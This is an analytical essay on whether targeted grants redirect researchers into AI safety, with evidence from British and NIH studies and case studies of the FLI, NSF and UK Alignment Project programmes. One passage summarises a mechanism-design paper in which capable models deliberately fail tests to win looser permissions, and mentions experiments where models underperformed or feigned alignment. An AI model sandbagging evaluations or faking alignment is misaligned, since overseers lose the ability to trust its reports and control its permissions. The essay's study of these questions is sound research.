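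These findings support Ren and colleagues' recommendation to measure each benchmark's correlation with capability instead of assuming it. They also make it harder to justify classifying whole research areas as safety or capability from one set of correlations. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on how agents fail, concludes that improvements in capability and safety are only partly correlated. It reports that training aimed specifically at safe behaviour reduced agents' vulnerability considerably more than general progress would predict, so this kind of work would pass the test of differential progress.

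### The case for a shared label

A common name can help people find research even when the research itself stays the same. A student who wants to work on safety is more likely to discover Nowak's group if it uses the word "safety", and a funder looking for someone to review a proposal on hospital scans is more likely to ask her. Conferences and journals need a name for a topic before they can invite papers on it. Students who join a group because of its label may also bring new interests, so a change of wording could come before a real change in the research.

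The history of nanotechnology gives this argument some support. Milojević found that terms such as "carbon nanotube" spread from a few disciplines to most of them in about ten years, which suggests that ideas were spreading between disciplines. It is less clear whether scientists from different disciplines interacted. One study Milojević reviews found surprisingly little interaction between the disciplines, while another, based on articles' references, found that the research drew heavily on different fields.

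A vague name can also be useful early on, when nobody can yet describe a field precisely. Arie Rip, a science policy scholar whose work Gläser and Laudel discuss, calls such names "umbrella terms". He observed that they help scientists win support for projects that are still taking shape, but can also suggest a joint effort where there is none. He also described how the promises scientists make to get money become expectations that their field has to meet. A professor who adopted the language of safety to get a grant might find a few years later that reviewers, students and funders expected her to do safety research.

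The best argument for tolerating relabelled research is that safety may need results that already exist in neighbouring fields. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that only five dealt with risks that are well documented elsewhere but rarely feature in safety evaluation. Their examples include unfamiliar inputs and worse performance on data unlike the training data. They argue that many well-understood machine learning problems should be recognised as safety concerns. On this view, an image recognition specialist who points out that her old work bears on safety is helping the field.

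Ren and colleagues would not spend safety money on problems that are likely to shrink as models improve. The disagreement is partly about which dangers matter. A hospital that uses a classifier today needs to know whether it will fail on an unfamiliar scan, even if a model released in two years would handle that scan correctly. A funder concerned with much more capable systems has less reason to pay for research on that failure.

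Both kinds of funder should still ask what their money adds. If Nowak's papers on accuracy are useful for safety but she would have written them anyway, an $800,000 grant buys only the connection between her work and safety. The funder could get that connection for much less by paying someone to test her existing classifiers on hospital scans and publish the results where safety researchers will read them.

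## What remains after the money ends

A grant may redirect a researcher only for as long as it pays her. Persistence is how much of the change in direction remains after the grant ends, and it can take three forms. The grantee may keep working on the new subject. Her students may keep working on it even if she doesn't. Or other people may take up the subject, so that the field keeps its new size even if the grantee and her students all leave.

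A programme can do badly on one of these and well on another. Suppose a funder pays 20 professors to work on detecting unfamiliar inputs, and 15 of them return to their old subjects when the grants end. Each professor trained two students, and 10 of those 40 students build careers on the problem. Five researchers elsewhere take it up after reading the grantees' papers. Twenty people now lead work on it, as many as during the grants. An evaluator who followed only the grantees would report that three-quarters of them had left. Counting everyone who leads work on the problem would show no decline, but it wouldn't show how many of the 20 would have taken it up without the programme.

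### Measuring what is left

To measure persistence among grantees, an evaluator needs figures from before, during and after the grant, and needs them for matched controls as well:

persistence = effect after the grant ÷ effect during the grant

Each effect is a difference-in-differences, measured from before the grant. Here are some invented figures for the percentage of papers on detecting unfamiliar inputs:

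| | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grantees | 0 | 50 | 20 |
| Matched controls | 0 | 10 | 15 |

During the grant, the effect is 40 points (50 for grantees − 10 for controls). Afterwards it is 5 points (20 − 15), so one-eighth of the effect remains. An evaluator without controls would have concluded that two-fifths remained (20 ÷ 50), because she would have attributed to the grant some interest in the subject that was spreading anyway.

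The effect can also disappear without any grantee leaving AI safety. If the grantees stayed at 50 per cent and the controls caught up with them, persistence would be zero by this formula. The grant would still have brought the grantees' work forward by a few years, which could matter a lot if the problem is urgent.

### What British grantees did next

The fullest evidence on whether grantees stay comes from Madsen and Nielsen (2024), who compared holders of targeted and open grants from two British research councils, one funding engineering and the physical sciences and the other bioscience. An earlier manuscript in Madsen's dissertation gives detailed figures for the same 10,475 grantees.

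Only 900 of the grants were targeted. The engineering council labelled its own targeted grants. For the bioscience council, Madsen and Nielsen counted any grant that addressed one of its priority areas, such as resistance to antimicrobial drugs, as targeted. That council considered relevance to its priorities but judged all proposals by the same criteria, so some of these "targeted" grants differed little from open ones, and stricter calls might have moved people further.

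Madsen and Nielsen matched the two groups on seven attributes. They divided numerical attributes, such as career length and number of earlier papers, into ranges, and compared grantees only with others who fell into the same ranges and held the same type of grant from the same council. For example, they would compare a chemist with 30 papers and a £400,000 targeted grant only with chemists who had similar records and open grants of a similar size. This left 5,184 grants. After matching, the average career length in the two groups differed by only about 0.05 years, but the groups still overlapped poorly on all the attributes combined. Madsen and Nielsen didn't match on topic, so two chemists in the same comparison could have been working on very different problems.

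For each grantee, they compared the topics of papers published before the grant, papers credited to the grant, and other papers published after it ended. A lower similarity means a bigger change:

| Papers compared | Targeted grants | Open grants | Difference after matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the grant and credited to it | 0.57 | 0.66 | −0.084 |
| Before the grant and after it | 0.74 | 0.75 | −0.021 |
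| Credited to the grant and after it | 0.60 | 0.65 | −0.037 |

Papers from targeted grants were less similar to the grantee's earlier work than papers from open grants were. The gap in similarity scores was 0.084 (95 per cent interval 0.058 to 0.111), or about a quarter of a standard deviation. If the scores followed a bell curve, the average targeted grantee would be at about the 40th percentile of open grantees for similarity to earlier work, and at about the 47th after the grants ended. The remaining gap of 0.021 is only just distinguishable from zero. In a second model, which deals better with the many scores of exactly 0 or 1, it was 0.015 and could have been due to chance. Madsen and Nielsen ran 72 versions of the analysis, and many of their estimates of the gap after the grant were close to zero.

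A few grantees may have changed their topics far more than the average. Madsen and Nielsen ranked all the grantees by how much their topics had changed and looked at the top quarter. For papers credited to the grant, the top quarter included 33.2 per cent of targeted grantees and 24.2 per cent of open ones, a gap of about nine percentage points. For papers published after the grant ended, the figures were 27.7 and 24.8 per cent, a gap of about three points.

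Targeted grantees also did not end up with a wider range of topics than open grantees, as a funder might have hoped they would by keeping their old subject and adding the new one. A measure of how many topics each person studied, and how distant those topics were from one another, showed almost no difference between the groups at any stage.

### Did they really go back?

Madsen and Nielsen conclude that both groups tended to revert toward their original research when the funding expired. The rise in similarity from 0.57 to 0.74 is consistent with this, but it could appear even if nobody changed course after the grant, because the 0.57 is for the papers from a single project and the 0.74 is for all the researcher's other work afterwards.

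The papers credited to Petra Nowak's grant had a similarity of 0 to her earlier work, but the similarity for everything her group published during the grant was 0.64. If the group kept publishing exactly the same mix after the grant ended, her score would rise from 0 to 0.64, and she would seem to have gone most of the way back to her earlier work even though she hadn't changed anything.

The comparison between the groups is more reliable, since Madsen and Nielsen measured both the same way. After the grants ended, the targeted grantees were hardly further from their earlier work than the open grantees were. They may have moved and then returned to their earlier work, or, as the Norwegian and Swiss results suggest, their work outside the grant may never have moved much. A longer grant might help keep people who would otherwise return, but it would do less for a professor whose grant was only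 a small part of her group's work.

The British figures hint that targeted grantees kept some of the funder's subject in their work after the grant. Their earlier work had a similarity of 0.57 to the papers the grant produced, and their later work had a similarity of 0.60. If they had returned fully to their earlier subjects, the second figure should also have been about 0.57. For open grantees, the similarity fell from 0.66 to 0.65. On the finer map, with 3,972 topics, it rose from 0.50 to 0.53 for targeted grantees and fell from 0.58 to 0.57 for open ones. The shift towards the grant's subject is small, and it may have happened partly because the councils chose themes that were already growing.

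Madsen and Nielsen followed some researchers for longer than others. Their topic map covers papers published from 2000 to 2017, so they could have nine years of later papers for a grant that ended in 2008 but only two for one that ended in 2015. The averages therefore combine people whose grants had just ended with people who had most of a decade to drift to other topics.

Many of the grantees probably led other funded projects too, a problem that Madsen and Nielsen acknowledge. Such grantees still had money from other grants after this one ended, though perhaps for other subjects.

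### The fading effect at NIH

Myers's study of NIH is the other main source for the claim that researchers go back to their earlier work, but descriptions of the result differ. According to Mancuso and Broström, winners of targeted grants at first published papers close to the topic of the call, but their papers became less close to it within a few years of the award. In *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?*, the ACSH article on Myers's working paper, Dinerstein (2019) goes further, calling the new direction "short-lived" and reporting that many researchers returned to their primary interests once the award ended.

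A chart in Myers's appendix is better support for the more cautious description. It plots the effect of winning on how similar a scientist's papers were to the call in each of the five years after the funding decision. A scientist who moves away from a call may have moved on to a third subject rather than gone back to her old one.

The timing also fits poorly with the claim that researchers leave when the money ends. The five years run from the decision, and Dinerstein says these grants typically last four years. If the effect faded within a few years, much of that happened while NIH was still paying.

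One possible reason is that successful projects move beyond the call's topic. A scientist who wins a grant to develop a way of sorting microbes might spend two years building the equipment and the next two using it to study a disease outside that topic. Her papers would gradually become less similar to the call, though NIH would probably be pleased with them.

The losers may also have caught up. Myers estimated the effect of winning by comparing winners with similar applicants who lost. Suppose in the second year winners score 60 for similarity to the call and losers 40, but by the fifth year the losers have found money elsewhere and both groups score 60. The effect of winning would have fallen from 20 to zero even though no winner had left the subject. NIH lets people rejected under a targeted call revise their proposals and submit them as open applications, but its data don't link the two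 applications, so Myers couldn't easily track how many did.

The average similarity of applicants' papers to the call, for winners and losers together, fell from about 83 before the decision to 59 afterwards. The two periods are probably not comparable, so this drop may not mean that applicants moved away from the topic. The average prominence of the journals they published in also fell by more than half, which is hard to believe of people who were mostly well established.

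Winners could also apply to renew their grants. Myers looked only at first-year funding, partly because more successful projects are more likely to seek and win renewal, so the chart doesn't separate scientists who kept their funding from those who lost it. Comparing those two groups would give more direct evidence on whether researchers leave because the money ends, although scientists who lost their funding may have had less promising projects.

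Myers, quoted by Dinerstein, wrote that "much larger, sustained levels of investments" would probably be necessary to produce meaningful long-run changes. That is plausible given how much it costs to move scientists at all, but it is a judgement, because Myers did not compare short grants with long ones.

### Was the money wasted?

If researchers go back to their old subjects, it is tempting to conclude that the funder wasted its money. Spelled out, the argument is:

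1. The funder wanted lasting research on its subject.
2. Grantees go back to their old subjects when the grant ends.
3. Once they have gone back, nothing remains that the funder wanted.
4. Therefore, the funder wasted its money.

Whether a funder wants lasting research depends on the programme. A funder that hopes to recruit people into AI safety wants them to stay. But NIH's microbiome call was for new technologies, so a team that built one and then left the field would have done what NIH asked.

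The evidence that grantees return to their earlier subjects is mixed. In Britain, targeted grants left researchers hardly further from their earlier work than open grants did, and NIH grantees' papers drifted away from the subject of the call for proposals. Neither study shows that grantees had moved most of their work to the funder's subject and then moved it back.

The argument is weakest in its claim that nothing remains after a grant ends. A grantee who leaves AI safety may have completed useful research, trained students who continue the work, or attracted money from other funders.

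### Completed results

The evidence is strongest for completed research. Myers found that targeted grants led to at least as many publications as open ones, and Dinerstein reports from the working paper that targeted grants raised a scientist's publications by 16 to 24 per cent. Other researchers can use Nowak's test set for years after she has gone back to image recognition, though they may not. The pivot penalty suggests that a newcomer's work gets less notice than a specialist's.

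On its own, the research produced during a grant is a poor reason to recruit outsiders. Suppose Nowak spends the first year of her three-year, $800,000 grant learning the subject. The funder gets two productive years, at $400,000 each. A specialist who already knew the subject would have provided three productive years, at about $267,000 each. If Nowak stays in the field and wins a second grant of the same size and length, the funder gets five productive years for $1.6 million, or $320,000 each.

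On these numbers, Nowak never becomes cheaper than the specialist, however long she stays. To justify recruiting her, the funder has to believe that she will do better work or that it has run out of good specialists to fund. If she leaves after three years, her papers are still useful, but the funder gets no further benefit from the year of training it paid for. Reversion therefore matters most to a funder that chose an outsider when it could have funded a specialist.

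### Students and collaborators

People often expect a grant's influence to last through the grantee's students, but the British, Swedish and NIH studies did not follow those students, so they offer no evidence either way.

Students have reasons to stay in the subject. A student who writes her doctorate on unfamiliar hospital scans has no earlier reputation to go back to, and leaving would mean giving up most of what she knows. But earlier research that Madsen and Nielsen cite suggests that scientists are especially likely to change topic when they finish a doctorate and become postdoctoral researchers. A student's next job is usually in another researcher's group, whose grants influence what she studies.

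Students and staff are also the most exposed when funding stops. *Science, Interrupted* examines laboratories whose grants the NIH renewed late. Over the two years around the delay, they cut their spending by more than 20 per cent in an average month and by more than 90 per cent at the lowest point, mostly by reducing their total payroll. All of them eventually got their money. A laboratory whose grant ended for good would presumably lose more of its people, who might continue to work on the subject at another university or abandon it.

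A funder could test whether a grant's effect lasts by comparing the students it supported with the same professors' students on other grants, and following both groups for several years. The students would have similar training, but the comparison would still overstate the grant's effect if those who already cared about safety had asked to work on the safety project.

Researchers may also keep the collaborators they met through a grant. Mancuso and Broström describe a study by Carayol and Lanoë of a French agency, founded in 2005, that awards both targeted and open grants. Scientists with targeted grants expanded their co-author networks more than those with open grants, although their research received fewer citations. If Nowak goes back to image recognition but still writes papers with the radiologist she met through her grant, she has an easy way to return to hospital scans. The French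 result concerns the number of new collaborators, so it doesn't show that the new partnerships kept scientists on the funder's subject.

### The next grant

There is good evidence that winning one grant helps a researcher win another. Thijs Bol and colleagues compared Dutch early-career researchers whose applications scored just above the funding cut-off with those whose applications scored just below it. According to The Scientist's *Study: Winning an Early-Career Research Grant Begets More Funding*, the narrow winners did better when the two groups sought funding again in mid-career. Reviewers had rated the two groups almost equally, so the first grant itself probably made much of the difference.

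This evidence is about funding, though, not research topics. A safety grant might make Nowak a stronger candidate for more safety funding, but it might equally help her win a large grant for image recognition and return to mainstream work.

Timing makes it harder to stay in safety work. An NIH application that succeeds on the first attempt typically takes 8 to 20 months to become an award. If safety funders took as long, Nowak would have to apply for her next grant between months 16 and 28 of a 36-month grant to avoid a gap. At the early end of that range, she might have only one or two papers on unfamiliar images to show reviewers, along with twelve years of papers on recognition, so it would be sensible to apply for more recognition work.

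Even researchers who win a renewal may have to wait for the money. The Good Science Project, which writes about American science policy, describes a study of laboratories that depended on one major NIH grant. Between 2005 and 2018, more than a fifth of their successful renewals came with a gap of over 30 days. *Science, Interrupted* found that laboratories with other grants cut their payments to employees less during such gaps. But those other grants may not support work on the new subject. If Nowak's only other grant is for image recognition, she can keep her students by moving them onto it, but they will then have to work on image recognition instead of AI safety.

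Private foundations might have more lasting influence if public funders follow them. In a study of Danish research funding from Madsen's dissertation, Madsen and Kaare Aagaard suggest that a foundation can give certain researchers and topics an early advantage, which public funders then amplify. The group that the foundation paid for is by then visible and well cited, so it looks like the safest choice to the next grant panel. They found signs of this in the funding records, including a large overlap between the diseases studied with public and private money. But both kinds of funder could have independently chosen diseases that harm many people. The data also included few grants aimed at specific social problems.

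### Growth through other people

A field can keep growing after its first grantees leave if their work persuades others that the subject is promising. Research on scientific prizes suggests that this kind of attention can help a topic grow without much extra money. Brian Uzzi and colleagues compared topics associated with prizes to similar topics that had none (Physics World, *Scientific fields that are awarded prizes see subsequent research boon, finds study*). The prizewinning topics grew faster afterwards, even though they received no more NIH funding than the others before or after the prize. The growth was greatest when the prize was for recent work.

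Uzzi's explanation is that scientists look for areas where they expect good returns, and a prize makes an area seem about to grow. A targeted call might have a similar effect, since thousands of researchers learn from it that a funder considers a subject important. If so, a programme would also influence some people who never applied, and a study of grantees would miss them. However, prize committees may be good at spotting topics that are about to grow, in which case many of the newcomers would have come without the prize.

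A call may also be a weaker signal than a prize, since it shows only that a funder hopes somebody will succeed in an area, not that somebody already has. And researchers who enter a subject because a funder has announced money for it have an obvious reason to leave when the announcements stop.

Inertia may help a large field stay large. Madsen cites several studies of biomedicine in which the best-funded topics were already well established and had received a lot of money in the past. A grant programme could therefore benefit from running until other funders regard its subject as established. If it stops sooner, its grantees have to compete for money that still goes mostly to older subjects.

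## What AI safety grant programmes have shown

Funders have issued calls for AI safety research since 2015, but none appears to have published a comparison of its grantees with similar unfunded researchers. Their announcements, rules and lists of winners don't show how much a programme redirected researchers into safety work. They do often show how close a winner already was to the subject, which limits how far the grant could have moved the winner.

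Three programmes have the fullest records:

| Programme | Awards | Total | Average award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 2015 | 37 | about $7 million | about $190,000 |
| NSF Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, first round, 2023 | 11 | $10.9 million | about $990,000 |
| UK Alignment Project, first round, 2025–26 | 60 | £27 million | about £450,000 |

### The Future of Life Institute's call

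In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit in Boston, held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI and issued an open letter calling for research to keep AI robust and beneficial. Many AI researchers signed it, including research leaders from Facebook, IBM and Microsoft. According to Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, this agreement prompted Elon Musk to give $10 million for research. The researchers' interest therefore came before the money, and some later applicants would have cared about safety without a call for proposals.

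FLI offered $6 million of Musk's gift in its first call, for small projects and for new centres on policy and forecasting. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) describes this as the first set of grants "explicitly seeking to fund mainstream academic work" on AI safety. Open Philanthropy's staff read the applications, decided that FLI would have to reject several promising ones, and added $1,186,000. Tegmark's *And the winners are…* (July 2015) announced that FLI had chosen 37 teams from almost 300 proposals to share about $7 million over three years. About one applicant in eight won a grant, much the same proportion as at the Swedish foundation.

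The money was modest for the effort of applying. The $7 million came to about $23,000 per applicant, and winning a grant took two rounds. FLI told finalists that proposals for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed. At the costs UNC published in 2023, $100,000 would support one doctoral student for little more than a year. FLI also capped overhead at 15 per cent, well below what universities commonly charge, and some applicants didn't know whether they were supposed to negotiate this with their institutions.

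Open Philanthropy spoke to several applicants who were thinking of withdrawing, and they stayed. But some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between the rounds. Open Philanthropy never got to ask those applicants why they left, but it suspected that the pressure on budgets had contributed, and that this might partly explain why relatively few winners worked on deep learning.

If the suspicion is right, Myers's work on switching costs would predict the result. A professor with plenty of other funding had little reason to write two proposals for a grant that would support one student, unless she already wanted to do the work. Small grants therefore select for people with an existing interest. They also give researchers little reason to feign interest, so relabelling work to get the money was probably less of a problem in 2015 than it would be with larger awards.

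Several of the 37 projects had nothing to do with recruiting machine learning researchers. They included a study of AI's economic effects, a project on human control of weapons and an Oxford–Cambridge policy centre. Other winners already worked on safety. One was Benja Fallenstein of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose project was about keeping superintelligent systems aligned with human values. Open Philanthropy's disclosure of its staff's ties to applicants and winners listed two proposals from that institute and five people connected with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, another early centre of safety research.

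But the call also attracted leaders of the mainstream field. Thomas Dietterich was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence when he won a grant, and Manuela Veloso, another winner, was a past president. Francesca Rossi, who also won a grant, was president of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence.

Open Philanthropy thought it fairly likely that some of the winning projects would have found money elsewhere, but "far from clear that the majority would have". Its staff had read the proposals, so this is a better guess than an outsider could make. But it leaves out the possibility that a professor whose proposal no one else would fund could still have done a smaller version of the work with an unrestricted gift, as Petra Nowak could.

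Another reason Open Philanthropy gave for adding money was that rejection might put talented applicants off safety research. The Swedish results offer some reassurance, since rejected applicants ended up working on topics about as close to the funder's subject as the winners did. However, the Swedish applicants could turn to other funders, and few others supported AI safety research in 2015.

The length of the projects was partly due to a condition on Musk's gift, which required FLI to spend $2 million in each of three years. One- and two-year projects would have left some of the money unused, so Open Philanthropy and FLI looked for short projects that could spread their grants over a longer period, and many of the teams they approached agreed. This kept those researchers involved in AI safety for longer at no extra cost, though nobody seems to have checked whether it made them more likely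 to stay in the field.

### Four grantees before and after

Some well-known papers by four of the established winners suggest that the move into safety could be short. A few papers cannot replace a full topic distribution, and the comparison has no controls, so it can only illustrate the possible histories.

| Grantee | Before the grant | Funded project | During and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuart Russell, Berkeley | Inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour (2000) | Learning what people value | Robots that learn a person's goals by working with her (2016) |
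| Thomas Dietterich, Oregon State | Test sets for anomaly detection (2013) | Detecting and explaining anomalies | Detecting objects of kinds absent from the training data (2018) |
| Stefano Ermon, Stanford | Approximate calculation with probabilities (2013) | Robust probabilistic inference | Calibrated uncertainty (2018), image generation (2019) |
| Manuela Veloso, Carnegie Mellon | Robots that guide visitors around buildings | AI systems that explain their decisions | Robots that describe their routes in words (2016) |

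Russell's case looks most like selection. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which he and Andrew Ng published fifteen years before the grant, deals with much the same technical problem as the 2016 paper, but for a different purpose. The 2000 paper treats inferring goals as a useful technique, while the 2016 paper presents it as a way to make AI systems pursue human aims. A topic distribution might barely show this difference. Russell has stayed in the field, but he also got a far larger grant from Open Philanthropy in 2016 to set up a centre at Berkeley, so his career can't show what a small award does without further funding.

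Dietterich is a more likely case of redirection. He told FLI that the grant would "launch work on the 'unknown unknowns'", meaning situations that a system's designers never anticipated. He already knew a good deal about anomaly detection, which finds unusual items in data, so moving to the recognition of unfamiliar objects was a small change. His group was still publishing on that topic when the three-year grant ended. The grant may not have caused the change, because many vision researchers became interested in unfamiliar inputs at about the same time.

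Ermon's project was also close to his earlier work. Open Philanthropy valued the project for its relevance to calibration, and he later published on that topic. But his most influential work from those years was ordinary capability research that helped to found the diffusion models now used to generate images. The grant may have added some safety work to his group's research without changing its main direction.

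Veloso had spent years building robots that work among people, so a robot that can explain where it has been was a natural next project. In 2018 she left to run AI research at the bank JPMorgan. Her publications changed subject after the grant, but her new job explains this better than the end of FLI's money does.

All four stayed close to what they already knew. This is consistent with the call having shifted their research slightly, but also with it having paid them to continue what they were already doing.

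### Robots, vehicles and power networks

Nowak's imaginary grant is modelled on NSF's call for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. Open Philanthropy gave $5 million to the programme, about a quarter of what NSF planned to spend over two years. In 2023 NSF announced 11 first-round projects worth a total of $10.9 million. The average award was about five times the size of FLI's, enough to support two or three students for several years.

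Most of the projects are about machines that move or control something. Going by NSF's summaries, eight of the eleven are about robots, vehicles, power networks, other autonomous systems, or reinforcement learning with safety guarantees, in which a system learns by trial and error without crossing certain limits. One, at Wisconsin–Madison, is about detecting unfamiliar inputs, the subject of Nowak's grant. The other two, one at Harvard and one at UCLA and Illinois, are about generative AI.

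Engineers in these subjects worried about safety long before anyone issued a call for proposals on it, since a robot that makes a mistake can hurt somebody. The summaries don't describe the winners' earlier careers, so we can't tell from them how many were already doing this work. However, NSF says that one University of Pennsylvania project will combine researchers' expertise in reinforcement learning, formal methods, learning theory and robotics, which suggests that the team already had these skills.

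There is more detail about another Pennsylvania project, in Mallon (2023), in *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants*. Nikolai Matni and George Pappas, who belong to the university's GRASP robotics laboratory, planned to make a four-legged robot safer in a loop:

1. Before deployment, train the robot on as many foreseeable difficulties as possible, including the worst ones.
2. During deployment, detect when it meets something outside its training, and balance caution against learning more about the new situation.
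3. Feed what it learned back into the next round of training.

Part of the research is working out which data matter most. A robot learns little about safety from hours of walking on flat ground, but one slip on a patch of oil may teach it how to avoid the next. Matni told Mallon that people were already doing versions of this "ad hoc all over the place", and that he wanted to make it systematic. The work may well be valuable, but this is a robotics laboratory working on robots, so the grant probably did little to redirect its research.

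The call's requirements help explain who won. NSF required every project to state its safety guarantees precisely and support them with rigorous evidence from experiments, mathematical proof or both. Control engineers do this routinely. They can write equations for how a robot's leg moves and prove that it stays within limits, but nobody can yet define precisely what it would mean for a chatbot to be safe in every conversation. The call also mentioned reverse-engineering the internal logic of trained models, but none of the eleven summaries describes such a project.

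The generative AI projects more plausibly marked a new direction for their teams, because language models had only recently become so prominent. But much of computer science was also turning to language models in 2023. An evaluator would need to show that these teams moved toward language model safety more than similar teams moved toward language models in general.

Whether the programme increased total safety research depends partly on where NSF's $15 million came from. If NSF would otherwise have spent it on open grants in computing, some of the same professors might have won those grants for similar work, and the main addition would be Open Philanthropy's $5 million. NSF has since archived the call. The three-year awards from the first round are only now ending, so it is too early to know what the winners will do without them.

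### The UK's Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with about £15 million from a coalition of public bodies, companies and charities. The fund later grew to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. It received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. UK AISI shortlisted 101 applications and funded 60, or fewer than one in 13 of those submitted.

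UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* welcomed people "just beginning to explore" the subject and said that researchers who had never considered it would be needed. But applicants had to list their team's five most relevant previous outputs, and reviewers judged whether the team had the experience and track record to deliver. Newcomers can most easily meet these requirements if they bring a method from another field. An economist, for example, can list five papers on incentives and propose to apply the same mathematics to AI. A researcher who would have to learn a new method as well as a new problem has less relevant work to list.

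UK AISI had also deliberately chosen subjects that it thought the safety community underrated, and it explained them in terms that specialists would recognise. One of the economics questions on its list was how to safely use an AI model known to be misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from those of its users. UK AISI suggested mechanism design as one approach, which is the branch of economics concerned with designing rules that lead self-interested people to do what the designer wants, as bidders do in a good auction.

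### Economists with a new problem

Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who are known for their work on mechanism design, won a grant to apply it to AI. By September 2026, they and Andrew Koh, of Columbia and Google DeepMind, had written a preliminary paper that credits the grant. The paper, *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026), treats an AI system as an agent whose aims and abilities are both unknown. It assumes that the system can hide an ability but can't fake one. For example, a model that can write working computer viruses can fail a test of virus writing on purpose, but a model that can't write them can't pass.

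One example concerns a company that tests a model before deciding how much to let it do. Suppose first that more capable models are also better aligned. The company can reserve wide permissions for models that pass hard tests. A capable model has every incentive to pass, and weaker, worse-aligned models can't. The company then does as well as it would if it knew each model's exact capabilities and goals.

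If more capable models are worse aligned, the company would like to restrict them more tightly, but a capable model will then deliberately fail the tests to get the looser permissions meant for a weak one. Bergemann and colleagues show that the company can do no better than to set one list of permitted actions for every model, which makes the tests useless. They stress that the setting is oversimplified. It represents the gap between the model's aims and the company's as a single number, and real systems may not have such tidy preferences.

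The paper applies the economists' own tools to a problem from AI safety. It builds on work that Bergemann and Morris published together in 2005 and 2019, and on a 1980s theory about what people can be made to prove. It also cites experiments in which AI models underperformed on purpose or pretended to share their developers' aims. An evaluator who compared its text with the economists' earlier papers would probably find a clear move toward the grant call's topic, but one who used citation clusters might still classify it as economic theory.

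This is the strongest candidate for redirection in any of the three programmes, because the paper is hard to describe as economics that the team would have written anyway under another name. The funder also seems to have influenced it, since Bergemann and colleagues thank Jacob Pfau, a member of the institute's alignment team, for helpful conversations. But plenty of economists have turned to AI without a safety grant, and one of the three authors has a post at an AI company. Bergemann and Morris also aren't machine learning researchers, so their case suggests that a call may bring a new discipline into safety, which is different from changing what a mainstream machine learning group does.

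### An optimiser that already existed

Another Alignment Project grant went to Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, who study how neural networks learn. An optimiser is the program that adjusts a network's parameters during training to reduce its loss, a measure of its errors. Silverstein had helped to develop an unusual optimiser, Energy Conserving Descent (ECD), before the call for proposals.

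A common optimiser works rather like a ball rolling downhill with friction. It comes to rest somewhere low, but it is hard to predict where. ECD removes the friction and makes the ball heavier as it descends, so that it slows down near the bottom while its total energy stays the same. In the simplest version, if the ball moves chaotically enough for long enough, the chance of finding it at parameters Θ follows a known formula:

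p(Θ) ∝ (F(Θ) − F₀)^(−ηd/2)

Here F(Θ) is the loss, F₀ is a guess at the lowest possible loss, d is the number of parameters, and η is a setting the researcher chooses. If ηd were 4, halving the gap between the loss and F₀ would make a point four times as likely. Real networks have millions of parameters, so the preference for low loss is much stronger.

UK AISI is interested in the predictability because developers who knew which solutions training was likely to reach might be able to steer it toward safer ones. The formula alone is not enough for this, because it depends only on the loss. Two sets of parameters with the same loss are equally likely, even if one produces a model with the goal of helping people and the other a model that only behaves as if it had that goal. The project is meant to find out whether developers can use the predictability to control training in practice.

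Much of the rest continues earlier research. *Improving Energy Conserving Descent for Machine Learning* (De Luca, Gatti and Silverstein, 2023) presented ECD as a general optimiser that matched or beat popular ones on a wide range of problems. ECD didn't work well on transformers, the networks behind language models. *Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training* (Silverstein, Kunin and Shyam, 2026) traced the problem to the attention mechanism, which decides how much each word should affect the processing of the others. Some of its parameters can rotate together without changing the network's output, and the rotation uses up energy that ECD needs to reduce the network's error. Adding small random biases stops this. In a network of 124 million parameters, tiny by current standards, the change made ECD competitive with one of the best existing optimisers.

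That paper is dated 2 February 2026, less than five months after applications closed, and it credits other funders. UK AISI says the Alignment Project will pay to test ECD at a larger scale, including whether a change to attention makes training faster and better, so one part of the funded project was already well under way. Silverstein and colleagues said they aimed to improve transformers in order to "further accelerate progress in artificial intelligence", though they also found that the biases they used made it easier to see which kinds of words a network was emphasising.

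The funder openly described ECD as an existing method, so none of this means that anyone misled it. The grant may still lead the team to study a safety question they would otherwise have ignored. An evaluator should look to the steering experiments for evidence of this. A faster optimiser would help people train any model, safe or not, and so would fail the test of differential progress that Ren and colleagues propose.

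### Other winners and the missing second round

Some other winners come closer to the mainstream of machine learning. Three Stanford professors have projects in the first round, according to Stanford MS&E. Ben Van Roy is building a general mathematical model of how training could produce an AI system that poses a catastrophic risk. John Duchi leads a project with Van Roy and Ramesh Johari on what data an AI system needs to reflect people's honest preferences. Van Roy's subject would be difficult to pass off as ordinary research on learning algorithms. Work on preferences is harder to classify because, like RLHF, it can improve a product as well as its safety.

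The winners also include LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. Few mainstream researchers have moved into safety as visibly as Bengio, but he had done so and founded LawZero before the call opened, so the grant can't have recruited him.

When UK AISI announced the winners, it said that applications for the next round would open in the summer, but they did not. Its later notice, *The Alignment Project*, says that applications are closed and that the institute is "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expects to run other academic grant programmes. Bergemann, Van Roy and the other newcomers have therefore lost the most obvious source of a second grant on the same subject.

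Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, and other members of the team that ran the Alignment Project have moved on to help found Resolution, a non-profit that aims to employ 40 to 80 people on alignment within two years. Neither Resolution nor UK AISI has linked their move to the missing round. Resolution has since announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), several times the combined amount awarded to the Alignment Project's 60 winners. Resolution mostly wants experienced researchers and admits it may be competing for them with other new groups.

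### Calls with less to go on

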